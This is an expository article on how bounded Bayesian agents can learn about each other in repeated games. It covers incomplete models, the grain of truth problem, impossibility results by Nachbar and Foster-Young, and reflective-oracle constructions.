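# Incomplete Models of Other Agents and Equilibrium Guarantees for Bounded Bayesian Agents

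## What is an incomplete model of another agent, and what is it meant to achieve?

An incomplete model of another agent is a hypothesis that limits what the agent may do without giving every event a probability. For example, "Bob never defects twice in a row" rules out some courses of events and leaves the others open, without saying how likely each one is. A complete model gives a definite probability to everything Bob might do, as a full simulation of Bob would.

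Incomplete models are an idea from game theory and learning theory, meant to let agents with roughly equal computing power learn about each other and reach the kind of stable outcome that game theorists call an equilibrium. Complete models seem unable to do this in general, because an agent must have more computing power than another agent to run a working copy of it. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies the theory of intelligent agents, proposed incomplete models in 2016 as a way around this problem.

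### A game to think with

Most of the ideas fit into one small game, the prisoner's dilemma. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each may either keep the cap or give it to the other. Let your own cap be worth 1 to you and the other cap 2. A swap then leaves each player with 2, and if both keep their caps each has 1. A player who keeps one cap and receives the other has 3, and the giver has nothing. With giving renamed "cooperate", keeping renamed "defect", and the players renamed Alice and Bob, the payoffs are these (Alice's first):

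| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice gets one more by defecting. The same is true for Bob, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 2 if both had cooperated.

In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and remember what happened, so a strategy becomes a rule that takes any history of past moves and returns an action. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, calls this a "policy". Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give two famous examples. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Both rules are short, but strategies in general are enormous because they must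 specify an action for every possible history, and ten rounds of this game have more than a million possible histories.

Comparing strategies requires a single number for the whole game. A common choice is the discounted average (1−γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), where rₙ is the payoff in round n and γ, between 0 and 1, measures the player's patience. The Alignment Forum post *infra bayesian haggling* uses this average for the same dilemma. A constant payoff of 2 per round has a discounted average of 2.

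A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against the other players' strategies. Suppose Bob plays grim trigger. If Alice always cooperates, she gets 2 each round. If she defects from the start, she gets 3 once and 1 ever after, which averages to 3(1−γ) + γ = 3 − 2γ. So cooperation is a best response when γ is at least 1/2. If every player's strategy is a best response to the others, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, they form an ε-Nash equilibrium. Two patient players of grim trigger are in Nash equilibrium and cooperate forever, but two players who always defect are also in Nash equilibrium.

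There are many equilibria between these. Alice's maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself whatever Bob does, is 1, which she gets by defecting. Roughly, the folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible pair of payoffs in which both get more than 1. A proof that two learners reach some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game would therefore be useful, but it would not guarantee them the payoff of 2.

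A correlated equilibrium loosens the Nash condition by letting players act on a common signal. It is a probability distribution over joint actions in which no player gains on average by departing from the action drawn for it. The game of chicken shows the difference, while the prisoner's dilemma does not, because defecting is better under any signal. In chicken, two drivers head for each other. If both stay on course they get 0, if both swerve they get 6 each, and if only one swerves that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. A device picks one of the three crash-free combinations with equal probability and tells each driver only his own action. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or stay, so he averages 4 by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. A driver told to stay knows that the other will swerve, so he gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. Each driver averages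 5 overall, compared with about 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium where both randomize independently.

Learning theorists usually judge a player by regret, the shortfall of its payoff from some benchmark. One common benchmark is the payoff from the best single action in hindsight, with the other player's moves held fixed. This ignores how the other player would have reacted to different actions, so a player can have zero regret while earning half of what was available. Suppose Bob plays tit for tat and Alice defects in every round. From the second round on, Bob defects too, and Alice earns 1 a round. Her regret is zero, because no single action would have earned her more against the moves Bob made. But if she had cooperated throughout, Bob would have cooperated too, and she would have earned 2 a round.

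### What goes wrong for a Bayesian agent

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the other player's strategy. After each round, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the observed move well and plays a best response to the resulting mixture.

Suppose Alice gives probability 1/2 to Bob playing tit for tat and 1/2 to Bob tossing a fair coin every round to choose his move. She is patient, so she cooperates, and Bob cooperates back. Each round in which both cooperate doubles her odds on tit for tat, so after five rounds they are 32 to 1.

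But suppose the real Bob plays tit for tat except in every hundredth round, when he defects regardless. In round 100, the probability of the tit-for-tat hypothesis falls to zero. Alice is left with only the hypothesis that Bob flips a fair coin, and the best response to that is to defect forever. Bob then defects too, and both their payoffs drop to 1 per round. More evidence doesn't help Alice, because a long run of defections is very unlikely under a fair coin but never impossible, and she has no other hypothesis to switch to.

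Alice's prior lacked a grain of truth, meaning it gave zero probability to the strategy Bob really uses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) starts from the classic result that Bayesian players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium when both their priors contain a grain of truth. The natural remedy is a larger prior that includes Bob's strategy and every other strategy anyone can think of for him, but using such a prior takes a lot of computation.

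### Why two equals cannot simulate each other

Suppose Alice predicts Bob by running a copy of him. If Bob predicts Alice the same way, her copy of Bob has to run a copy of Alice, which has to run a copy of Bob, and so on. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) describes the result as an infinite chain of sub-simulations.

Counting steps also shows that Alice and Bob cannot both simulate each other in full. If Alice runs all of Bob's computation and then does anything with the answer, she needs at least one more step than he does. If Bob does the same with Alice's computation, he needs at least one more step than she does, which contradicts the first requirement.

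In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarks that Alice needs only a bit more computational power than Bob to predict him. He compares this with the known fact that a program taking about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. The obstacle appears when Alice and Bob each want to predict the other.

A cleverer method than simulation does not, in general, get around this problem. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, takes any program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s, and builds a second program that runs the predictor on the sequence so far and outputs the opposite. The predictor is always wrong, though the second program is only a fixed amount longer. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex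 itself. Random guessing does not help, because the second program can estimate the odds and output whichever symbol the predictor assigns the lower probability. Legg adds that the argument also applies to computing time, since flipping a bit takes almost no computation. In the game, some Bob with barely more computing power than Alice's predictor can run it and do the opposite.

The physicist David Wolpert proved a related limit without counting steps. According to the first theorem of *Physical limits of inference* (2007), no two inference devices can infer each other, in a precise and fairly weak sense of "infer", unless the set-up of one partly controls the set-up of the other.

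These results rule out a general method, but some agents can still predict each other. Two agents that always cooperate can predict each other with no extra computation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a less trivial case, in which programs can read each other's code. Their program cooperates outright with 1 percent probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's action. When it plays against itself, it halts with probability 1 and cooperates, after an average of 99 nested simulations. This avoids the infinite regress, but it requires the opponent's source code, the chain of simulations has no maximum length, and a designer has to program the strategy in beforehand. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the approach also avoids the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason.

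### Kosoy's alternative

Incomplete models rely on the fact that something can be far more complex than the learner and still have a regularity that the learner can grasp. Legg's paper also contains an example of this, an arbitrarily complex string followed by endless 0s. A predictor that always answers "0" is about as simple as a program can be, and after finitely many mistakes it predicts this sequence perfectly.

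Kosoy's 2016 proposal extends this to regularities that determine only part of what happens next. She reasoned that an agent cannot simulate its equal without falling into the loop, but it may still observe certain facts about its equal's behaviour. In her two-bit example, the model specifies only that the second bit differs from the first. It excludes 00 and 11 and allows 01 and 10, without specifying how probable each of those two is. Uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty.

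An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would have to assign specific odds to the first bit, such as even or nine to one, and could be badly wrong about them. The incomplete model is compatible with any odds. Formally, it is the set of all the resulting distributions. It is still a real hypothesis, since a single 00 refutes it. It is useful to anyone who can bet on the second bit after seeing the first, but not to someone who must bet on the first bit.

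People rely on incomplete models of others all the time. Other drivers have brains as complicated as one's own, but to cross a junction on green, it is enough to know that almost all of them stop on red. A driver can do this with no idea where the others are going, what they are thinking about, or how fast they will pull away later.

Alice could have used a fact like that, such as the model "as long as Alice has cooperated from the start, Bob defects at most once in any hundred rounds". The Bob who ruined her Bayesian calculations satisfies this model. It doesn't specify when he will defect or what he might do after she defects, so many different Bobs satisfy it, including some much too complicated for her to simulate. Alice can still act on it. If she cooperates throughout, the worst case it allows is 99 rounds at 2 and one at 0, an average of 1.98 a round. The value of a model is the payoff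 an agent can secure in the worst case the model allows. Here the value is at least 1.98, while Alice's maximin payoff was 1.

Kosoy's follow-up post, *towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction*, expresses the general hope that even if the environment is arbitrarily complex, an agent can quickly learn a simple incomplete model that the environment conforms to and use it for long-term planning. The abstract of a later paper by Kosoy, reprinted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2018), places learning with incomplete models between the realizable setting, where the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, and the unrealizable setting, where the learner has no such assurance.

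The benchmark for regret changes accordingly. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study a learner whose hypotheses are partial specifications, with an adversary free to choose anything the true specification permits. They measure the learner against the best strategy for someone who knows the true specification but not the adversary's choices. In the running example, Alice should come to earn about as much as if she had been told the one-in-a-hundred rule at the start. Kosoy and Pathak's motive is partly practical, since they picture many AI systems acting for different users, each with only partial information about the others. In such a world, it is hard to justify assuming that every learner is more expressive than its surroundings.

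### The two questions

In 2016 Kosoy set out a research programme that was expected to prove that agents using such models converge to strategies that survive the repeated removal of dominated ones, under fairly general conditions, and to Nash equilibria under further assumptions about the game. These results had not yet been proved. A Nash equilibrium requires Alice to best respond to what Bob really does, but the value of her model is only a lower bound on her payoff. In the example, Bob defects in round 100 anyway, so Alice could defect in round 99, collect 3 instead of 2, and avoid extra punishment by cooperating again in round 100. She would then average 1.99 a round. Her model describes Bob's behaviour only when she has never defected, so it gives her no reason to try this.

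A model must be true for a guarantee to hold, but truth alone is not enough. "Bob will either cooperate or defect" is true and easy to learn, but its value is 1, which Alice could get without knowing anything about Bob. A useful model must be strong enough to have a value above 1 and simple enough for a bounded agent, one with limited computing time or memory, to find and use. It must also remain true while Bob learns about Alice and changes his play in response.

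## Why can't equally powerful Bayesian agents learn complete models of each other?

Bayesian agents learn to predict each other when each one's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy. Such priors are hard to find. An agent's strategy is its best response to its own prior, and in many games that response is more complicated than any strategy the prior covers. If Alice and Bob have equally broad priors, each may therefore play a strategy that the other's prior ruled out.

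Kalai and Lehrer proved the positive result in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), for a fixed group of players who repeat a game forever and see every move. Each player is a Bayesian agent who knows his own payoffs, discounts the future and plays a best response to his beliefs. He need not know the others' payoffs. If every player's belief contains a grain of truth, then for any ε > 0 there is, with probability 1, a time after which play is close to some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This means that the probability of any future event under the players' real strategies differs by less than ε from its probability under the equilibrium.

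### From a grain of truth to accurate forecasts

Suppose Alice's prior gives positive probability λ to Bob's true strategy. For any record of play, let P be the probability of Bob's moves under his true strategy, and Q their probability under Alice's prior. The true strategy alone contributes λP to Q, so the ratio P/Q never exceeds 1/λ, however long the record grows. But each round in which Alice's forecast differs from Bob's true probabilities raises the logarithm of this ratio on average. Since the ratio is bounded, her forecast errors must shrink toward zero.

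The ceiling also limits how many bad forecasts Alice can make. In a game with two actions, her squared errors add up, on average, to at most ½ ln(1/λ). If she gave Bob's true strategy one chance in a thousand, that is about 3.45. She can then expect to be wrong by ten percentage points or more in at most about 345 rounds of the whole infinite game. (An error here means a wrong probability. If Bob tosses a fair coin, Alice has nothing left to learn once she forecasts 50 percent.)

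David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962. Their theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that Alice gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true strategies. This condition is slightly weaker than a grain of truth, but it ensures that her beliefs merge with the truth. Her probabilities for all future events approach the true ones, even for events that depend on the whole infinite remainder of the game.

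Alice can learn to forecast the next few rounds without a grain of truth. Suppose Bob tosses a biased coin every round and Alice spreads her prior smoothly over all possible biases. Her prior gives Bob's exact bias probability zero, so it contains no grain of truth, but her forecasts for the next round still converge to the coin's true probabilities. However, her beliefs about the infinite future never merge with the truth. If the coin's probability of heads is 0.3, she always gives probability zero to the true statement that heads will be exactly 30 percent of Bob's moves in the long run.

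### From forecasts to equilibrium

The players' forecasts become accurate only about histories that actually occur, so the players may not be in equilibrium even if both play best responses to their forecasts.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Alice assigns 99 percent probability to Bob playing grim trigger and 1 percent to his cooperating no matter what. Bob believes the same about her. With γ = 0.9, each expects an average of 2 from cooperating and about 1.22 from defecting, so both cooperate. Now suppose both are in fact playing the second strategy, cooperating no matter what. Their beliefs contain a grain of truth, and their forecasts are perfect from the first round. Yet either could get 3 in every round by always defecting. Neither will find this out, because the two hypotheses differ only about what happens after a defection.

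They behave exactly as two grim-trigger players would, and two grim-trigger players are in Nash equilibrium, even though their own real strategies are not. The general proof uses the same kind of substitution. At any history that a player could reach only by deviating, it replaces the other player's real response with the response the deviator expects. The new strategies produce nearly the same play, and no player can gain much by deviating from them. So the theorem describes the play an observer would see, and the players may remain wrong forever about what would have happened if they had deviated.

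Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must also come close to an exact Nash equilibrium, with ε = 0. Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, showed with a six-player game that it need not. In certain rounds of this game, four players randomize between left and right. In the nth such round, everyone except a fifth player, C, wrongly believes that C will choose left with a tiny probability δₙ³. The payoffs magnify this mistake, so the four choose left with probability ½ + δₙ instead of ½. If δₙ shrinks like 1/√n, the errors in belief have a finite sum and preserve the grain of truth, but the squares of the shifts in behaviour have an infinite sum, so a statistician with the full record could distinguish this play from that of any exact equilibrium. Play still approaches exact equilibria over any fixed number of coming rounds, and Levy notes that the example depends on very specially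 chosen payoffs. He left the question open for two players and for typical games.

### The conflict between predicting and optimizing

All of this assumes a grain of truth. Alice cannot get one by preparing for every possible Bob, because for any forecasting rule there is a Bob who does the opposite of what it predicts, as in Legg's construction. She has to consider a smaller set of strategies. If she can list them, she can give each one positive probability, and she will learn to predict any Bob who uses one of them. But Bob is optimizing too, so her list needs to include his best response. Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996) showed that in many games it will not, as long as both players' lists are reasonably even-handed.

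The game of matching pennies shows why. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. If the sides match, Alice wins 1 from Bob, and otherwise Bob wins 1 from Alice. In the only Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, both toss a fair coin in every round. Suppose each player thinks the other is using one of three strategies, "always heads", "always tails" or "toss a fair coin", each with probability 1/3.

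If Bob opens with heads, Alice rules out "always tails", and "always heads" becomes twice as likely as the coin. She now expects heads with probability 5/6, so she should play heads. If he opens with tails, she should play tails. None of the three strategies lets her do this, since none of them reacts to anything. An obvious best response is to play either side in the first round and then stick forever with whatever Bob showed first. Bob's counterpart is to stick forever with the opposite of what Alice showed first. If both do this, the first round decides everything:

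| First round (Alice, Bob) | Every later round | Winner of every later round |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | heads, tails | Bob |
| heads, tails | tails, tails | Alice |
| tails, heads | heads, heads | Alice |
| tails, tails | tails, heads | Bob |

In the top row, Alice sees heads once and then tails forever. This rules out both "always heads" and "always tails" and leaves her certain that Bob tosses a coin. Every choice is equally good against a coin, so she expects to do no worse if she keeps playing heads. She loses every round while giving tails a 50 percent chance, even though Bob is certain to play it.

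Nachbar claims only that optimization and open-mindedness do not rule out this bad outcome. It is not inevitable, because Alice is indifferent and might start tossing a coin herself. The players also cannot begin with the equilibrium strategy and let the evidence confirm it. Tossing a coin throughout is a best response only for a player who gives "always heads" and "always tails" zero probability, which means having equilibrium beliefs before the game starts.

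A longer list does not help. For any deterministic strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy in which he computes her next move and shows the other side. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) calls this the evil twin of her strategy. The twin is the same rule with the labels swapped, so if Alice's list includes her strategy, an even-handed list for Bob includes the twin. If Alice can learn to predict every strategy on Bob's list, then when she plays her strategy against its twin, she will come to foresee a loss in every round for as far ahead as she cares about, when she could break even by flipping a coin. Continuing would no longer be a best response to her beliefs, so the strategy was never a best response to her prior. This argument rules out every deterministic strategy on her list. It also rules out randomized strategies, because a randomized strategy can be a best response only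 if every deterministic strategy it might end up following is also a best response.

The general theorem is that three properties of the players' lists cannot hold together:

- Learnability: whenever both players use strategies on the lists, each learns to predict the path of play.
- Diversity: for every deterministic strategy on one player's list and every way of relabelling its actions, the other player's list has a strategy that almost always plays the relabelled action. And every randomized strategy on a list has a deterministic variant there, which only picks actions that the original chooses with at least some fixed probability.
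- Consistency: each player's list contains strategies that are as close as one likes to a best response to his own belief, in every situation he thinks possible.

Near-best responses fail as well. For players of any patience, the theorem covers games in which a player can guarantee a higher payoff by randomizing than with any fixed action. In matching pennies, a player can guarantee 0 by randomizing but only −1 with a fixed action. Rock–paper–scissors, many coordination games and the battle of the sexes (a couple want to go out together but prefer different places) also qualify. If the players are impatient enough, the theorem covers every game in which neither has a weakly dominant action, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. It doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is dominant. An impatient Alice can always defect, whatever she believes,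 and any sensible list includes "always defect".

### When the players do not know each other's payoffs

Giving up diversity, which looks like the easiest property to drop, does not solve the problem for games like matching pennies if the players are even slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that no prior works in this case, whichever strategies it leaves out.

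In the illustration, the players win treats instead of money. Depending on the sides shown, one player gets an ice cream cone or a milk shake, and the other gets a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat. Suppose first that both care only about the current round. If Bob were sure to show tails, Alice would forecast this and show tails to match him. But Bob would forecast her choice and show heads instead. So both can forecast well only if at least one of them is randomizing.

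But a rational player randomizes only when exactly indifferent between moves. If Bob forecasts that Alice will show heads with probability 0.127, he is indifferent only if his tastes for the four outcomes exactly satisfy a particular equation. His forecast depends on the moves so far and not on his tastes, and only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so there are only finitely many such equations. If his tastes were drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

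The theorem extends this to players who look ahead. Its conditions are these:

- The underlying game has two players, finitely many actions and payoffs that sum to zero, and all its Nash equilibria give every action positive probability.
- Before the first round, chance adds a small independent amount to every payoff, once and for all, from a continuous distribution on an interval around zero.
- Both players know this distribution, but each sees only his own payoffs.
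- Both are perfectly rational, with any discount factors below 1, and learn only from the moves they observe.

If the interval is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict and play never settles near Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their next-round forecasts goes to zero, which still allows occasional bad forecasts.

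Most of the proof goes into ruling out that patient players might find a predictable pattern that suits them both. If both forecast well, their expected winnings must nearly cancel, and since each can nearly break even by tossing a coin, neither can expect to win much. But if Alice were almost sure to show heads next, Bob could foresee it, win the round, and toss coins from then on, which would earn him more than his small expected winnings. So both must randomize for many rounds in a row. Each must then be exactly indifferent between, say, showing heads throughout those rounds and showing tails throughout. When payoffs are random, such indifference has probability zero.

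This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's work, because a continuous range of tastes can produce a continuous range of possible Bobs, and Alice cannot give each of them positive probability. Kalai and Lehrer also have a positive result for games with private payoffs, but Levy's restatement of it assumes that the possible player types form a discrete list and that the players start in an equilibrium of the larger game.

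### Learning only what optimal players do

In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replied to Nachbar that learnability is too strong a requirement. Alice only needs to learn to predict the play that actually results when both agents optimize, not every strategy on the list. Norman proves that this weaker property, together with consistency, still leads to approximate Nash equilibrium.

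The change matters because in some games the evil twin's strategy is bad for the twin himself. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 1 if they show the same side of a coin and nothing otherwise. The twin of any strategy of Alice's always shows the opposite side from her, so both get nothing. A Bob who optimized and could predict her would never do this. In matching pennies, however, the twin wins every round, and Norman calls him an "evil genius".

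Norman distinguishes the two cases by calculating the highest payoff Alice can get from any one action if Bob plays a best response to it, choosing the one worst for her if he has several. This payoff is 1 in the coordination game, above her maximin payoff of ½, and −1 in matching pennies, below her maximin payoff of 0. When it is below the maximin payoff for both players, as it also is in rock–paper–scissors, the old conflict arises again, at least for impatient players. The conflict does not arise in battle of the sexes or in coordination games generally.

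Norman describes priors under which learning succeeds in a class of coordination games. Each player believes that the other's strategy depends on at most the last κ rounds, with κ large enough, and spreads the prior evenly over all such strategies. The players then have near-optimal strategies under which they eventually coordinate by chance and repeat what worked, which makes them easy to predict from then on. Best responses would still break the memory limit on other paths, but optimal play does not reach those paths. The argument fails if each player knows only that the other's memory is finite, without knowing the limit.

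So Bayesian learning is possible when optimal play settles into something simple, but not when good play has to remain unpredictable, as Foster and Young's theorem would suggest. Part of the difficulty in the unpredictable case is that players optimize exactly. Norman cites 2015 work by Yuichi Noguchi in which players have carefully designed priors and optimize only approximately, shifting their choices smoothly as payoffs change. In games with slightly random payoffs, these players approach approximate equilibria.

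### Priors limited by complexity

For agents of equal computing power, the natural prior covers every strategy up to some level of complexity, and Nachbar's argument can then be made by counting machine states. Suppose Alice's prior for matching pennies covers every strategy that a machine with at most n internal states can carry out, where the machine reads both players' moves. Suppose also that her best response needs no more than n states. Swapping heads and tails in that machine's output gives its evil twin, which has the same number of states and is therefore in her prior. She would then learn to predict the twin, so her strategy could not have been a best response. Any best response therefore needs more than n states.

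The three-strategy example is the case n = 1. A machine with a single state follows the same instruction every round, such as "heads" or "toss a coin". It would need at least two states to react to what Bob showed.

If Bob's prior has the same limit, his best response is also too big for Alice's prior, and neither prior has a grain of truth. Alice can raise her limit until it covers Bob's strategy, but this makes her own strategy bigger and puts it further outside his prior. When complexity means program length, swapping the labels adds a few lines, so a prior over all programs of up to n lines guarantees only that the best response is longer than n minus those few lines. Nachbar traces the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid, who pointed out in 1985 that a Bayesian's forecasting rule is, loosely speaking, more complicated than any process the Bayesian considers possible.

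Removing the limit altogether doesn't solve the problem. There are countably many computable strategies, so a prior can give each a positive probability. But no program can list them all without also listing programs that never give an answer, so no program can compute such a prior. Nachbar proves that in matching pennies and similar games, no computable strategy comes close to a best response to such a prior. If Alice's prior is computable, a program can find a near-best response, but the prior must leave out some computable strategies, and Bob's may be among them.

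Limits on computing power could in principle help by keeping the troublesome strategies off both lists. Nachbar notes the irony that rational learning might then work only for players of bounded rationality. But the limits would have to exclude the right strategies for each game, and he sees no reason to expect that they would. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that does contain a grain of truth. These oracles are idealized devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that may consult the oracle themselves.

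## Can a shared oracle make complete models possible?

In theory, Bayesian agents of equal power can hold complete models of each other, learn from play and approach Nash equilibrium if they can all consult the same reflective oracle. This approach is the main rival to incomplete models, and it already had convergence theorems in 2016, when Kosoy's programme had only conjectures. However, no program can compute such an oracle, and it is hard to explain how separate agents would come to share one.

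### How random answers stop the regress

More computing power does not by itself let two equally powerful agents predict each other. Suppose Alice had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop. She could predict Bob if he were an ordinary program. But if Bob has the oracle too, he is no longer an ordinary program, and in general she cannot predict him. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposes a different device that may answer some questions at random.

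A question to this oracle consists of a program and a number p, and it asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may toss coins, and it may consult the oracle itself. For programs that always finish with a 0 or a 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

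Suppose a contrary program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes would make the program output 0, and a definite no would make it output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and that is the case where the rules permit a random answer.

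The same thing happens in matching pennies. Alice, who wants the sides to match, asks whether Bob's program shows heads with probability greater than 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is yes. Bob asks the same about Alice's program, and shows heads if the answer is no. Suppose Alice were more likely to show heads than tails. The oracle would have to answer yes to Bob, so he would show tails. It would then have to answer no to Alice, so she would show tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that she favours tails leads to a similar contradiction. The oracle must therefore answer each of them by tossing a fair coin, so both play the Nash equilibrium. Neither program runs the other, so there is no infinite chain of simulations.

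Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this works in general. In a one-round game, agents can choose their actions by asking the oracle which action has the higher payoff. These agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle obeys its rules on their questions. Fallenstein and colleagues also used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle obeys the rules on all questions at once.

### A class of strategies that contains its own best responses

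These agents know each other's programs. If Alice does not know Bob's program, she needs a prior over possible programs, some of which never give an answer. Leike and colleagues use the oracle to repair these faulty programs.

The construction starts from a list of every program that can toss coins and consult the oracle. Alice asks the oracle whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than p. As p increases, the answer switches from yes to no at some threshold, which she treats as the program's probability of outputting 1. For a program that always finishes, this is the true probability. For one that may run forever, the rules don't fully determine the threshold, but one always exists. Alice can locate it to within about 0.001 in ten questions by halving the interval each time. Every program on the list therefore defines a proper strategy, and Alice can give each one positive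 weight. Her forecasts are a weighted average of theirs, and a program with the oracle can produce this average.

It remains to show that her best response is also on the list. With the oracle, she can estimate each action's expected payoff as precisely as she likes. But no finite precision can confirm that two payoffs are exactly equal, so a program that kept refining its estimates until one action came out ahead might run forever. Instead, she writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2, where V₁ and V₂ are the expected payoffs of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. The answer is yes if the first action is better and no if the second is. If they tie, the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal. This procedure is itself a program that consults the oracle, so it is already on the list. The same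 is true of Bob's best response, so each prior contains a grain of truth.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explains that Nachbar's theorem, which seemed to rule this out, does not apply because the class violates one part of his diversity condition, the requirement that every randomized strategy have a deterministic variant. The paper's counterexample is a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program on the list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic program on the list is certain to disagree with this strategy in some round, so none can be its variant. Alice has deterministic best responses, but they typically fall outside the class. The evil twin of her randomized strategy is harmless because the oracle answers each query independently and the twin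 cannot predict how her ties will break.

Wyeth and colleagues have a more limited reply to Foster and Young, whose randomly drawn payoffs almost never leave a player exactly indifferent. They answer that their class is countable, so it cannot include arbitrary real-valued payoffs, and that the oracle's freedom over programs that never finish is enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. But a number drawn from a continuous distribution is almost never one that a program can compute, even with the oracle, so Foster and Young's theorem still holds in the setting for which they proved it. The reply works for agents whose payoffs have a finite description, as any digital agent's would.

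Once the grain of truth condition holds, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to any computable game that the players know and repeat forever. Leike and colleagues asserted this in 2016, and Wyeth and colleagues supplied the full construction and proof. The players need not know that the others are Bayesian.

### When the players do not know the game

Players can fail to learn best responses if they also have to learn the rules of the game, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob play matching pennies without knowing it. Each sees only their own actions and whether they won. Alice repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while Bob always shows heads, so she wins two rounds in three. Both have dogmatic priors that give high probability to the hypothesis that any change from their current habit will bring a payoff of zero forever. Neither thinks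 experimenting is worth the risk, so neither gets evidence against this hypothesis. Yet Alice could win every round by always showing heads, and Bob could win every round by showing the opposite of her pattern. If Bob knew the rules, he would not accept winning only a third of the rounds, because he could win half on average by tossing a coin, whatever Alice does.

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, forces the players to experiment. Alice draws a hypothesis at random according to her current probabilities (her posterior) and acts as if it were true for a while before drawing again. If she gives 5 percent probability to the hypothesis that changing her habit is harmless, she will act on it in about one draw out of twenty. To test each hypothesis, she must follow it until the remaining rounds carry only a small share of the total discounted weight. If γ is 0.9 and the share is 1 percent,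 this takes 44 rounds. The required share shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, so the trials get longer.

If all the players use Thompson sampling over the class of environments that programs with the oracle can compute, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a given player's strategy is an ε-best response tends to 1. Leike and colleagues stated this result in 2016, and Wyeth and colleagues extended the oracle to cover players with different sets of actions. The result holds in every computable extensive-form game, a very broad class of games in which players move over time and may each see only part of what happens. The players need not know how many opponents they have, or whether they have any.

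However, by the time a player finds a best response, she may have lost the chance of a higher payoff. Suppose Bob plays grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Alice draws the hypothesis that he always cooperates. She defects, and he defects forever after. Defecting is now her best response, so the guarantee holds, but she gets 1 a round when she could have had 2. The benchmark is the most she can still get from her present position, so it ignores what she has already lost by experimenting. Kosoy also pointed out that Thompson samplers must sacrifice many such stretches of play before they converge. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the players may also respond badly in situations they never reach.

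### What "limit-computable" promises

No program can compute a reflective oracle, even roughly. Suppose a program could compute, to within 1/3, the oracle's probability of answering yes to any question. The contrary program could then calculate the oracle's answer to the question about itself, instead of asking the oracle, and do the opposite. Its output would be certain, so the rules would require the oracle to answer definitely, and the program would make that answer wrong.

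Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable, meaning a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to the right answers. The program puts all possible questions in order. At stage k, it has a table of answer probabilities for the first k questions, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and checks the table by running the programs in those questions for k steps. If it finds no consistent way to extend the table, it goes back and changes earlier entries. It has to do this only finitely many times at each stage, so every answer eventually settles. But the number of possible tables is enormous, already about 10³⁰ at stage 10.

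The strategies in the convergence theorems can be limit-computable too, and Wyeth and colleagues conclude that programs can approximate their solution arbitrarily closely. This is a weak guarantee for a bounded agent. A program that computes a hundred digits of π stops when it has them. Alice can stop the oracle program at any time and use its current guess, but she cannot in general know how good the guess is, because an answer that has stayed the same for a billion steps may still change.

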